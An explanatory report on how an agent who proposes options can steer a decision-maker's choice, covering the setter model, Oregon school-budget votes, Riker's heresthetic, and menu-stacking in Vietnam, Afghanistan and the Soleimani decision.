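# How an agent that proposes options can steer the choice of the person who decides

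## What does it mean to steer a choice through the options offered?

An agent steers a choice by shaping the options that the decision-maker sees so that the decision-maker's choice serves the agent's aim. The agent needs no authority over the decision. A minister picks from the courses of action in a civil servant's paper, a patient picks from the treatments a doctor brings up, and an engineer may approve or reject a plan that an AI system wrote. In each case, the one who proposes can settle a good deal before the other chooses.

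In this report, the principal is the person or body that makes the final choice. The agent is the adviser, official or AI system that finds, designs and presents the options. The menu is the set of options the agent presents. The fallback is what happens if the principal rejects all of them, which is often that things stay as they are. The agent's favourite is the option it wants the principal to choose.

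Economists call the tension between these two parties the principal-agent problem. The principal relies on the agent because the agent knows more, but the agent wants something else. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, survey a branch of the theory in which the agent proposes an action and the principal accepts or rejects it. Each available action *i* has a value *X_i* for the principal and *Y_i* for the agent. Only the agent sees these values; the principal knows only the probability distribution they come from. The principal also cannot pay the agent by results to align their interests. Hajiaghayi and Shin give the examples of a regulator who can only accept or reject what private firms propose, and of an investor whose financial adviser has no contractual stake in the investor's returns.

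They trace this work back to the economist Bengt Holmström, who in 1978 studied the reverse arrangement, in which the principal sets the permitted actions and the agent, who alone knows the circumstances, picks one. In steering, the agent sets the options and the principal picks one.

### A hospital, a director and a booking system

Suppose a hospital director wants shorter waiting times and asks an adviser for plans. The adviser's only goal is for the hospital to buy a certain booking system, and he is indifferent to waiting times. The director can hire staff, extend opening hours or buy the system, and she can combine the system with either of the other two plans. If she rejects every plan, nothing changes.

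The numbers below show how much each plan is worth to her after costs. The booking system alone is worth 2 more than doing nothing. Adding it to another plan lowers that plan's worth by 1, because it then costs more than it contributes.

| Plan | Worth to the director | Does the adviser get what he wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff | 8 | No |
| Hire staff and buy the system | 7 | Yes |
| Extend hours | 6 | No |
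| Extend hours and buy the system | 5 | Yes |
| Buy the system | 5 | Yes |
| Do nothing (the fallback) | 3 | No |

The director hires staff when she can choose from the full menu. She gets 8 and the adviser gets nothing. His interest in the booking system does not harm her as long as she can see the whole table and act on it.

The table also gives a measure of steering, which is the difference between 8 and the worth of the option the director chooses. How often she accepts the adviser's proposals would be a poor measure, because an adviser whose proposals she always accepts may be steering her or may have learned what she likes. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already finds palatable. Congress passes every one of them, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress.

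### Four methods

The simplest way for an agent to steer such a choice is to leave options out, so that the principal never considers them. The agent can also offer a weakened rival, which is a worse version of a competing option than it could have offered. It can build a shared item into every option, so that the principal can't avoid that item by choosing a different option. Finally, the agent can leave the substance of the menu alone and change its presentation. This includes the order and wording of the options, the default (the option that takes effect unless the principal actively picks another), and decoys (options added to change how the others compare, which the agent doesn't expect anyone to choose).

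Presentation differs from the other three in a way that a little notation brings out. Write *M* for the menu, *f* for the fallback and *u(x)* for the worth of option *x* to the principal. A principal who reasons without error takes the best thing on offer and so receives

max *u(x)*, over all *x* in *M* ∪ {*f*}.

Leaving an option out removes a member of *M*. Weakening a rival replaces some *x* with an *x′* for which *u(x′)* < *u(x)*. A shared item *s* turns every *x* on the menu into *x + s*, which is worth less to any principal who would rather not have *s*. Each of these moves can lower the maximum itself, and the principal can't recover the loss by reasoning well, because the better option is no longer available. The fallback limits the loss, so a director who reasons well never ends up below 3. Political economists use what they call the setter model to study how close to that limit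 an agent can push the principal.

A principal can reason flawlessly and still lack full knowledge or the ability to write plans. A director who knew about the staffing plan and could draw it up herself would add it to the adviser's page. These three methods work when the principal depends on the agent for the options, because she doesn't know what else is possible or has no way to add it.

Changing how options are presented doesn't change which one is best. Reordering a menu leaves the same options on it, and a decoy adds an option that isn't the best. Someone who knows what each option is worth to her and compares them correctly will choose as before. The influence of presentation therefore mostly depends on some human weakness, such as tiredness or a habit of judging an option by those shown near it.

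In two exceptional cases, the way options are presented can affect the choice without any lapse in reasoning. First, a director who is unsure what the plans are worth may sensibly read a default as the adviser's recommendation. The default then gives her information, though possibly bad information. Second, the principal may be a group that votes. One majority may prefer *a* to *b*, another *b* to *c*, and a third *c* to *a*. The group then has no best option, and the order in which the options come up can decide the result.

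### How political scientists came to the idea

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider contrasted politics with a college debate, where the two sides agree beforehand on what they are debating. He argued that the sides in politics rarely agree on this because "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" (quoted in context on the site Quotewise). The reference entry *E. E. Schattschneider* names agenda-setting as the book's major contribution, meaning that people compete over which conflicts get space on a crowded agenda.

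Bachrach and Baratz used this idea to criticize many of their colleagues for assuming that power appears only where somebody makes a decision. They proposed also studying "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Voting records can't reveal this practice because the issues it excludes never come to a vote.

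Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, identified a weakness in the concept. It doesn't separate what someone covertly keeps off the agenda from what stays off because of a general bias in the community. The distinction matters for steering too, because a missing option is not by itself evidence that the adviser left it out on purpose. The adviser may never have thought of the plan, or may have assumed that no hospital would consider it.

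William Riker, who brought game theory into political science, called this activity heresthetic, or heresthetics, from a Greek word for choosing. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) defined it as the "dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in their memoir *William Harrison Riker*, say he coined the word in that article, though the article itself cites an earlier piece of his for the term. Heresthetic can take what people want as given and rearrange the alternatives, whereas rhetoric tries to change what they want.

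Riker's example is the Constitutional Convention's decision in 1787 on how to choose the American president. He sorts the methods into nested sets. The delegates considered only some of the feasible methods, and the feasible methods were only some of the possible ones. Hereditary succession was technically workable in 1787, but for ideological reasons no one considered it, so the option was missing even though no agent had removed it. *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)* (McLean, 2002) quotes a later and less tidy image from Riker, in which politicians draw the issues for consideration out of a "misty swamp" of things that people talk about.

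For most of the summer the leading proposal was that the national legislature should elect the president. The Convention adopted it three times. Then on 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who supported the proposal, moved that the two houses vote in a joint ballot. The motion passed by seven states to four, but it alarmed the small states, which would have lost the equal weight they had in the Senate. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature, took the opportunity to move for a system of electors, and the vote was tied.

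Riker reads these votes as a cycle, though one tie leaves it not quite complete. Legislative election in its old form had beaten electors, electors had now tied with the joint-ballot version of legislative election, and the joint-ballot version had beaten the old form. The delegates saw only a deadlock and passed the matter to a committee, most of whose members were opponents of legislative election or their allies. The committee devised the electoral college, which offered something to nearly every group that might object to legislative election. Electors would meet in their own states, so those from distant states wouldn't have to make a long journey. State legislatures would decide how to appoint them, which left room for a popular vote. The small states got more electors than their populations warranted, and the Senate would decide if no candidate had a majority. The delegates moved that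 last power to the House of Representatives, voting by states, and approved the plan by nine states to two.

So the delegates kept the right to choose throughout, but a committee with the power to propose wrote the option that won. The delegates could still have gone back to legislative election. Rutledge moved to do so and lost, with two states for him, eight against and one divided. The committee prevailed by inventing an option that a majority liked better. Heresthetic therefore covers more than steering at the principal's expense, because an agent can use the same power to offer the principal something better than the existing options.

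The story also rests on some inference. Riker supposes that Morris put the compromise together but admits that nobody knows for certain how it came about, and he says that one anecdote can't establish a general rule. Epstein and Shvetsova (2002), in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court*, report that other scholars later questioned whether Riker's work on the subject could be the basis for a new theory of politics or was the idiosyncratic product of one gifted man.

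### Why steering is not lying

An adviser who lied about the hospital plans would give the director a false belief about one of them, for instance that hiring staff is worth 4. But he can also steer the director's choice without saying anything false. He can leave a plan out, or weaken a rival plan and then describe it accurately. He can include the shared item in every plan and openly list its price. He can also choose the order of the plans, which makes no claim about them.

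The formal work on delegated choice makes the same separation by assumption. In the standard model that Hajiaghayi and Shin describe, the principal can verify the proposed action's value. The usual defence is that carrying out the action would expose a false report, or that the agent has a reputation to protect. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that the assumption is often unrealistic for one-off dealings or where checking takes substantial resources. But even if the agent must be honest about the proposal, the conflict between principal and agent remains, because the agent still decides which action to propose.

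The line between steering and deception is sometimes thin. If the director asks whether these are all the plans worth considering and the adviser says yes, knowing of a better one, he has lied. If she doesn't ask, she may still assume that an expert's list contains the best plans he could find, and he may be counting on that. Bachrach and Baratz describe something close to this when they define manipulation as one party disguising the nature and source of a demand so that, if the disguise works, the other doesn't know a demand is being made. Philosophers dispute whether steering is always manipulation. It doesn't always involve disguise, since an adviser could state on the first page that he wants the booking system sold and still leave out the staffing plan.

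A director who suspects her adviser of lying can check each statement in his paper against the facts. She may find nothing false even if he has steered her, because to detect steering she would need to compare the plans in the paper with the plans he could have included.

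## How much can an agent gain by leaving options out?

Suppose the hospital adviser writes a paper that lists only one plan, buying the booking system. The director compares that plan, worth 5 to her, with doing nothing, worth 3, and buys the system. From the full list she would have chosen to hire staff, worth 8 to her, so the omission leaves her 3 worse off.

An adviser who controls the list of options can gain more when doing nothing is worse for his client. If doing nothing were worth 6 to her, she would turn down the system on its own, and he could get her to accept it only as part of a better plan. If doing nothing were worth 0, she would accept even a much more expensive system, as long as it left her slightly above 0. In the original table, doing nothing is worth 3, so he can reduce her payoff by at most 8 − 3 = 5.

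### The setter model

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal worked out this idea for local governments where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. The standard theory predicted that spending would match what the median voter wants, meaning the voter in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. That prediction relies on competition, because a candidate who proposes too much can lose to a rival who proposes something closer to the middle. But a school superintendent who writes the only budget on the ballot has no rival. Romer and Rosenthal called someone with this power the agenda setter, and their theory became known as the setter model.

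It is easiest to follow with a single principal. Let *x* be the amount to spend, *p* the amount she likes best and *q* the fallback, which lies below *p*. Assume that she minds a dollar too much exactly as much as a dollar too little, so that

*u(x)* = −|*x* − *p*|.

She accepts a proposal if she likes it at least as well as the fallback, which means that *x* can't be further from *p* than *q* is:

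|*x* − *p*| ≤ *p* − *q*.

Solving for *x* gives the proposals she will accept:

*q* ≤ *x* ≤ 2*p* − *q*.

Now let *a* be the amount the agent would most like to spend, and suppose that *a* is above *q*. The agent proposes *a* if she would accept it, and otherwise proposes the largest amount she would accept. The result is

*x*\* = min(*a*, 2*p* − *q*).

The table works this out for a principal whose ideal is 10.

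| Fallback | Result if the agent wants as much as possible | Result if the agent's own ideal is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 |

When the agent wants as much spending as possible, lowering the fallback by one unit raises spending by one unit. The principal ends up as far above her ideal as the fallback is below it, so she is no better off than if she had said no. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, but an agent that doubted this could ask for slightly less. The agent does this by leaving out 10 and every other amount she would have preferred. An agent with a more modest aim does less damage because it stops at its own ideal.

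Romer and Rosenthal prove that, while the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the amount the setter can get approved. The exact numbers depend on the symmetry assumption, but this result requires only that each voter has one best level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level on either side. If the fallback is already at or above the median voter's ideal, a setter who wants more can't win a vote for any increase.

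Voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them. In the table, officials get 20 when they can spend nothing without a vote, but only 12 when they can spend 8 without one. If officials need approval for every dollar, a no vote leaves voters with no service at all, and officials can use that prospect to get more spending approved.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same lesson to a bill then before Congress, which would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from zero at least every five years. The bill was meant to get rid of outdated programmes, but they suggested that it might instead strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators weren't willing to lose, as long as those agencies still wrote the proposals.

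Romer and Rosenthal's other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and pay for it with a special tax. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition wouldn't affect how large the new one should be, because the old one comes down in any case. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority of their three imaginary voters will approve a new bridge even though all three would prefer a cheaper one.

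### What happens when the assumptions fail

In this model, the agent is in a strong position because it makes one proposal that nobody can amend, and it knows what the principal will accept. If any of these conditions fails, the agent has less power, but it may still have some.

The right to amend makes the largest difference. A principal who can change 16 to 10 before she votes will do so, and the fallback no longer affects the result. (Amendment rights also have drawbacks, which are discussed with the other safeguards.) A second proposer could have a similar effect by offering 12 against the first proposer's 16. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition would bring spending all the way back to the median voter's ideal.

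An agent that can put two proposals on the ballot has a reason to offer only one. If it offers 12 alongside 16, voters can avoid 16 by choosing 12. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014) therefore predict, in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, that an agent allowed to make one or two budget proposals will make one.

The situation is different if the agent can make another proposal after a rejection. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) describes a setter who can hold several votes but can't predict who will turn up. The setter does best to propose a large budget first, in the hope of a favourable turnout, and to reduce it after each defeat. This result assumes that voters don't look ahead. Voters who expected a smaller budget next time would have a reason to reject the first one. A principal who could commit to such rejections would have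 an acceptance rule, a defence that needs separate treatment.

An agent's uncertainty about what the principal wants can also protect her. Suppose the fallback is 4 and the agent thinks her ideal is either 8 or 10. She will accept up to 12 in the first case and up to 16 in the second. A proposal of 12 is therefore sure to pass, while 16 passes only if her ideal is 10, and otherwise spending falls to 4. An agent that wants the highest spending on average should propose 16 only if it thinks the chance that her ideal is 10 is above two in three. If it proposes 12 and her ideal is in fact 10, she ends up 2 away from her ideal instead of 6. An agent that knew her ideal would never lose a vote, so failed proposals are a sign that real agents are guessing.

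Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the law fixes the fallback, so the setter can't change it. An agent who could worsen the fallback would gain by doing so. A highway department that neglected the old bridge, for instance, could ask for more money for the new one.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test the model because its school districts had very different fallbacks, for reasons that had little to do with what their residents wanted in the 1970s. Under state law, a district's fallback was the most tax it could raise without voters' approval, and the superintendent couldn't change it. That amount came from a tax base that was tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. In many districts the fallback was zero. According to Education Week (1989), 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base at the end of the 1980s and had to ask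 their voters for money every year.

At least one district carried out the threat behind a low fallback. In autumn 1985 the district of Sandy cut $114,000 from its budget and told voters that the schools would close unless they approved a property tax of $2.2 million, which would have cost the average homeowner $14 more. The levy failed by 35 votes. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the schools closed three days later and that the district was soon preparing to ask voters a fourth time.

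Ladha and colleagues studied budget votes in 111 Oregon districts for the school year 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, tax price (what an extra dollar of spending per student costs a household in tax) and the number of students per household. On the average proposal of $957 per student, that is a difference of about $137. The model predicts higher proposals below the line, because a superintendent can ask for more when a no vote would close the schools.

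The fit is worse above the line. Proposals there tended to rise with the fallback, whereas the simple formula 2*p* − *q* has them fall. Ladha and colleagues point out that the theory allows either direction once turnout is uncertain. This part of the data is then consistent with the theory but can't count as support for it. The 1971 evidence mostly supports the claim that closure is a powerful threat, and we can learn less from it about small changes in a fallback that voters could tolerate.

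The same study suggests that voters misjudged the fallback. The state gave districts about $229 per student on average, whichever way the vote went. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked 97 per cent of this aid, acting almost as if it didn't exist. Voters who overlook the aid think that a no vote would leave the schools poorer than it would, and they also underestimate the total they are approving. On these estimates, each dollar of state aid led to a dollar of extra spending and no cut in local taxes, and the aid raised proposed budgets by roughly 30 per cent. In many districts, the mistaken view of the fallback raised proposed budgets by up to a further 14.3 per cent.

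If this is right, an agent can gain by leaving out facts about the fallback as well as by leaving out options. But the study included no survey of what voters knew. The 0.97 comes from fitting a model to spending figures, and anything else that kept state money in school budgets could produce a similar number.

Other results from Oregon fit the model badly. A setter who knew what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. Another 25 passed one at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Districts that lost also did not lower their requests step by step, as the theory of repeated votes predicts they would. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for slightly more. Only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent.

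Ladha and colleagues think turnout may explain why an unchanged budget could pass on a later attempt. They cite an earlier study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then approved an identical one after more women with school-age children turned out. Some people who first voted no may also have changed their minds as closure came nearer. On this account, the fallback is still why the budget passes, but it influences voters only after the first defeat.

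In May 1984, Oregon voters approved only 15 of 105 school levies, according to Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984). A state official, Jan Ryan, said that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets for the next ballot. If she was right, these voters were holding out for a better offer, which the basic model assumes voters don't do.

### What happened when Oregon raised the fallback

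Comparing districts at one moment can mislead, because districts with low fallbacks may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure. A better test is to see what happens when the fallback itself changes, as it did in Oregon.

On 19 May 1987 the state's voters passed a measure that became known as the safety net. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*, 55.54 per cent voted in favour. A district that lost its budget vote could now keep levying up to the amount voters had last approved, and its board had to rework the budget to fit. For many districts, the measure raised the fallback from little or nothing to roughly the previous year's budget.

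The setter model predicts that superintendents will lose much of their power over the vote. If residents' ideal is 10 and last year's budget was 8, the most that can pass drops from 20 to 12. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, compared the years before the change with 1987 to 1990, when the safety net was in force. They found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

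Voters used their new freedom to refuse levies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reports that 19 districts fell back on the safety net after levies failed in August 1987, and another 18 did so after votes on 15 September. Before the measure, some of those districts might have had to close their schools.

This is the strongest evidence for the model, because the rule changed for the whole state at once and no superintendent chose it for his own district. Voters still may not have got the budgets they wanted, because a higher fallback can preserve increases the agent has already won. Suppose a superintendent had used a fallback of zero to push spending up to 20 when residents wanted 10. The safety net would then have made 20 the new fallback. Voters could block any further increase, but voting no wouldn't bring spending down, except to the extent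 that inflation reduced the real value of a fixed sum.

### Evidence from other places

Outside Oregon, the results depend on what the agent wants. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 school districts in New York State for 1975–76, of which 142 failed to pass their first budget. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximizing setter, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. The formula min(*a*, 2*p* − *q*) allows for this, since an agent that wants less than it could get proposes only what it wants. But district size is only a rough measure of officials' ambition. Romer and colleagues note that it may also reflect how much residents want to spend and how much they disagree with one another.

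Romer and Rosenthal helped conduct nearly all of these tests. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) separately studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that spending was related to the characteristics of the median voter, but that the decisions of school boards and administrators also mattered. This suggests officials have less power than in the pure setter model, where they get as much spending as voters will accept. McCarty and Poole studied bargaining between American presidents and Congress and found strong evidence for the basic structure of the agenda-control model, but rejected several of its predictions. They suspect that presidents influence which bills Congress proposes, or that the two sides don't know each other's wishes as well as the model assumes.

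Together, these studies support the claim that a bad fallback strengthens whoever writes the proposal. They give much less support for the exact figure of 2*p* − *q*, because real agents misjudge what they can get and some don't try to get all of it.

### Why nobody misses the missing option

Oregon's voters knew that the superintendent had left a smaller budget off the ballot, but they couldn't vote for it. The hospital director may not know that an option is missing. If the staffing plan has never occurred to her, she won't ask for it, and she won't feel that the adviser has restricted her choice.

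An experiment published in 1978 by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggests how easily this can happen. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that wouldn't start. People estimated how often each branch was the cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. People who saw it put about 8 per cent of failures in the seventh branch.

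Other people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have risen to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. People spread most of the missing share over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

The experiment doesn't show whether people failed to think of the missing causes or counted some of them under a heading that remained, for instance by treating an ignition fault as a battery problem. The subjects were also judging causes rather than choosing between plans, but the director faces a similar task when she looks at a list of three plans and estimates how likely it is that a better one exists.

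She could try to think of that better plan herself. In the 1980s, Charles Gettys and colleagues studied how well people do this, using practical problems such as a shortage of parking at a university. They asked each person to suggest solutions, then compared these with the pool of good solutions that many people had produced. Individuals typically missed a large part of that pool.

These people were working alone on an open question, with no adviser trying to mislead them. A director with a finished paper in front of her may do better, because a very short list can make her suspicious, though what a principal can safely infer from an adviser's silence is a separate problem. But she can be suspicious without knowing what is missing. Unless she or someone else comes up with the staffing plan, she still has to choose between the booking system and doing nothing.

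## How does an agent gain by weakening the rival options?

Leaving the staffing plan out works only if the hospital director doesn't think of it herself. If a ward manager has already told her that the clinics are short of nurses, she will ask why the adviser hasn't proposed hiring any. He can avoid that question by including a poor version of the plan in his list.

Suppose he lists all three plans, but writes up the two rivals in versions worth only 4 to her.

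| Plan | Worth of the best version | Worth of the version he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Hire staff | 8 | 4 |
| Extend hours | 6 | 4 |
| Buy the system | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing (the fallback) | 3 | 3 |

The director buys the system and ends up 3 worse off than she would be with the best staffing plan. She lost the same amount when he left that plan out, but now his paper covers every idea she had heard of. Both rivals are also better than doing nothing, so neither looks like it was added just to fill out the list.

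The adviser only needs to make each rival slightly worse than his favourite. He must lower the value of the staffing plan by a little more than 3 and that of the longer hours by a little more than 1. If the director judged every plan exactly, a rival worth 4.9 would be weak enough. Since she may misjudge them, he has reason to weaken the rivals further, though a very bad one might make her suspicious. As with omission, the fallback still limits what he can get her to accept.

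Weakening a rival option is a smaller-scale omission, since the adviser leaves out the good version of a plan and puts a worse one in its place. This is harder to catch than leaving out the whole plan. The director only needs to know that hiring staff is possible to notice that a staffing plan is missing, but to catch a weakened one she needs to know that somebody could have written a version worth 8. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents who control which options a principal can use, describes how a principal who knew every available option could deter omissions. She could commit to giving the agent his worst outcome whenever he reported less than the full set. He would then reveal everything, as long as her preferred choice was no worse for him than the punishment.

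### Ways to make a rival worse

The adviser could design the staffing plan badly, for example by hiring nurses for the mornings although the queues form in the evenings. He could make it expensive by using agency nurses where permanent staff would do. Or he could make it extreme by doubling the staff of every department, which would shorten the queues but at a ruinous cost. In each case he can describe the plan truthfully.

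An official who describes a good rival plan but gives a false price for it has lied. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) models false figures of this kind and shows that, under some plausible conditions, government bureaus will overestimate the costs of their programmes and underestimate the benefits. This result concerns a bureau's own programmes rather than rival options. But it depends on politicians having difficulty observing what a bureau produces, and that difficulty would also protect an official who overstated the cost of a rival.

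An adviser can also weaken a rival just by working on it less. Suppose that each draft of a staffing plan is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and each draft of a plan for the booking system anything from 0 to 6. The adviser has time for ten drafts. He shows the director his best draft of each kind and tells her correctly what it is worth. If *n* is the number of drafts and *c* the highest possible worth, the best draft is worth on average

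*cn* / (*n* + 1).

The table compares an even split of his time with a lopsided one.

| Drafts of the staffing plan | Drafts of the system plan | Average worth of the best staffing draft | Average worth of the best system draft | Chance that the system wins | What the director gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 4% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 54% | 6.5 |

The adviser raises the system's chances from 4 per cent to 54 per cent by spending his time unevenly, without sabotaging anything. The director loses because the adviser neglected the more promising kind of plan. If both kinds had the same range, the way he split his time would still affect which kind won, but she would get the best of ten equally promising drafts either way.

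Researchers have paid less attention to how people design alternatives than to how they choose among them. *The Design of Alternatives in Organizational Contexts*, a pilot study, calls design a neglected part of decision-making. Its three case studies gave clear evidence that the way people design alternatives affects what an organization decides, though three cases can't show how large the effect usually is.

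### Three models of officials who stack the deck

In *Stacking the Deck*, Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen (1987) analysed the weakening of rival options as a contest between an official who designs programmes and a political superior who chooses among them. They started from empirical studies suggesting that officials with a strong sense of mission bias their designs to make the superior more likely to choose the kind of programme the officials want. The superior may expect this and try to regain control. What she can do depends on what the official wants, and each of the three models in the paper makes a different assumption about that.

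In Model 1 the official cares only about the mission. The superior controls him by rejecting inferior proposals and by considering new options from other policy specialists. The hospital example shows why she might need both. If the director rejects everything on the adviser's list, she gets 3, so he has little reason to fear that she will turn down a system worth 5. Now suppose that another specialist could give her a staffing plan worth 7, and that the delay would cost her 1. Rejecting the adviser's list is then worth 6 to her, and he can't sell her the system on its own. The specialist has in effect raised her fallback. This works only if someone else has the necessary expertise and doesn't share the official's mission. (The costs of keeping such people available belong with the other safeguards.)

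The official in Model 2 cares only about his budget. His superior sets up an incentive scheme before he starts work, which reduces the bias in his search for options. The director could promise the adviser's office a budget increase that depended on how far waiting times fell, whichever plan she adopted. The adviser would then have a reason to spend his time on the most promising plan. Such a scheme isn't possible in the theory of delegated choice described earlier, where the principal can't pay the agent by results. The scheme requires measuring the results, which is harder for a foreign policy than for a hospital queue.

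In Model 3, the official cares about both budgets and programmes, and the superior uses incentives and her right of final review to reduce the manipulation. An official who believes in a programme may give up some of his budget to get it, so a reward that would satisfy an official who cares only about budgets may not be enough for him.

A superior who misreads an official's motives may therefore choose the wrong control. The promise of a larger budget won't influence the official in Model 1, who doesn't care about budgets. But she can't learn from the models which kind of official she is dealing with, and an official who wants a programme for its own sake can easily claim that he only wants what works.

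### Placing the favourite between two extremes

American officials use the name "Option C" for one version of this practice, in which an official presents his own recommendation as the sensible middle course between two extremes. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts described it in their history of decision-making in the Vietnam War, where the middle course was sometimes "Option B". *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (The National Interest, 2013) quotes their description of papers that surrounded Option B with false alternatives, "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war".

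In the spending example from the setter model, the principal's ideal is 10. Suppose the agent offers her 0, 16 and 40. She picks 16 because it is the closest to her ideal. She would also have picked 16 if the agent had offered only 0 and 16, so the 40 makes no difference to a principal who compares correctly. She is harmed by the absence of 8, 10 and 12, which she would have preferred to 16. The 40 may still help the agent by making the menu seem to cover the whole range. It may also make 16 look moderate, an effect that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

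In Vietnam, the middle option was usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, between total withdrawal and dramatic escalation. The National Interest points out that each increase looked like the only reasonable choice, while the total became enormous. This is partly because repeated increases compound. If a government increases a commitment by a fifth at each of five reviews, the commitment ends up about two and a half times as large, even though nobody proposed that total as an option.

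Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, argued that the presidents who made these decisions knew the risks and were clear about their aims, so it would be too simple to conclude that officials tricked them into the war. They also described Option B as a way to placate both hawks and doves inside the government by letting the bureaucracy find its own common ground. If so, the false options may have come from officials who disagreed with one another and settled on a proposal that none of them had to oppose. Whether or not anyone meant to steer the president, he still had no well-developed alternative to that proposal.

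The same pattern appeared in the debate over Afghanistan in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more troops and placed that request between a smaller option of 10,000 to 11,000, mostly to train Afghan forces, and a larger one of 85,000. Earlier that year Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, had presented his own review in the same form. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in The National Interest, "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was." President Obama eventually sent 30,000 troops and said they would begin to leave after 18 months. He could choose a number he hadn't been offered because a troop number is easy to change, whereas a director can't improve a staffing plan just by changing a figure.

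Principals who recognize the practice may make it worse. A former White House official told the writer Rosa Brooks that military planners who expect the president to halve every request ask for 100,000 troops when they think a mission needs 50,000. Once other agents do this, an honest agent who asks for 50,000 gets 25,000, so he has to inflate his request as well. The National Interest adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether relations between the White House and the military had reached this point.

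### The president who took the extreme option

An agent who lists an extreme option also risks the principal choosing it. This may have happened in the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that operates abroad. After a rocket attack on an Iraqi base killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019, the Pentagon gave President Trump a list of possible responses.

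According to a New York Times report republished by Firstpost, officials included killing Soleimani among Trump's options mainly to make the others seem reasonable, and didn't expect him to choose it. He rejected it on 28 December and approved air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia instead. Protesters then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and by 2 January he had chosen to kill Soleimani, which stunned top Pentagon officials. The report relied largely on unnamed officials. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, said that some of the other sources' claims were false, but didn't say which.

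NBC News gave a different explanation later that month, citing five current and former senior officials. It reported that the option was on the list because Trump had authorized the killing seven months earlier, on condition that Iranian aggression caused an American's death and that he gave final approval to any operation. NBC News also reported that Mark Esper, the defence secretary, set out the arguments for and against the killing but made clear that he favoured it.

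If the New York Times was right, officials offered the option as a decoy and wrongly expected the president to reject it. They may have been overconfident because his two predecessors had rejected killing Soleimani as too provocative. If NBC News was right, the president had already approved the killing on a condition that had now been met, and the man presenting the option wanted him to take it. The case would then be no evidence about the danger of listing extreme options as decoys, because nobody had listed this one as a decoy.

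Later accounts by the participants support parts of both reports. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, wrote an account that Middle East Transparent republished as *Inside the decision to assassinate Iran's ruthless general*. He says that soon after taking command in March 2019 he asked for a plan to strike Soleimani, and that his staff had been refining a range of options for months. On 28 December he sent Soleimani's name forward among the possible targets, but he preferred to strike the militia's supplies. He also wrote a paper on the risks of killing Soleimani, though he didn't recommend against doing so. By his account, Trump gave the order on 29 December, before the attack on the embassy. In Schifrin and Sagalyn's *Former CENTCOM head's new book reflects on leading most active command*, a 2024 television segment, McKenzie said that he did recommend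 the strike, because of intelligence that Soleimani was coming to Baghdad to coordinate attacks.

Esper's memoir gives a similar account. According to The Dispatch's *Esper Paints Chaotic Picture of Trump Administration's Middle East Policy* (2022), he and Milley first urged Trump to consider lesser targets, and Esper endorsed the strike later as the intelligence grew. Given how long the military had worked on the option, these accounts make it unlikely that it was included only to make the milder ones look better. They fit the claim that military leaders at first hoped the president would choose something milder. But both men were writing afterwards about a decision they had helped carry out, and the unnamed officials may also have wanted to distance themselves from it.

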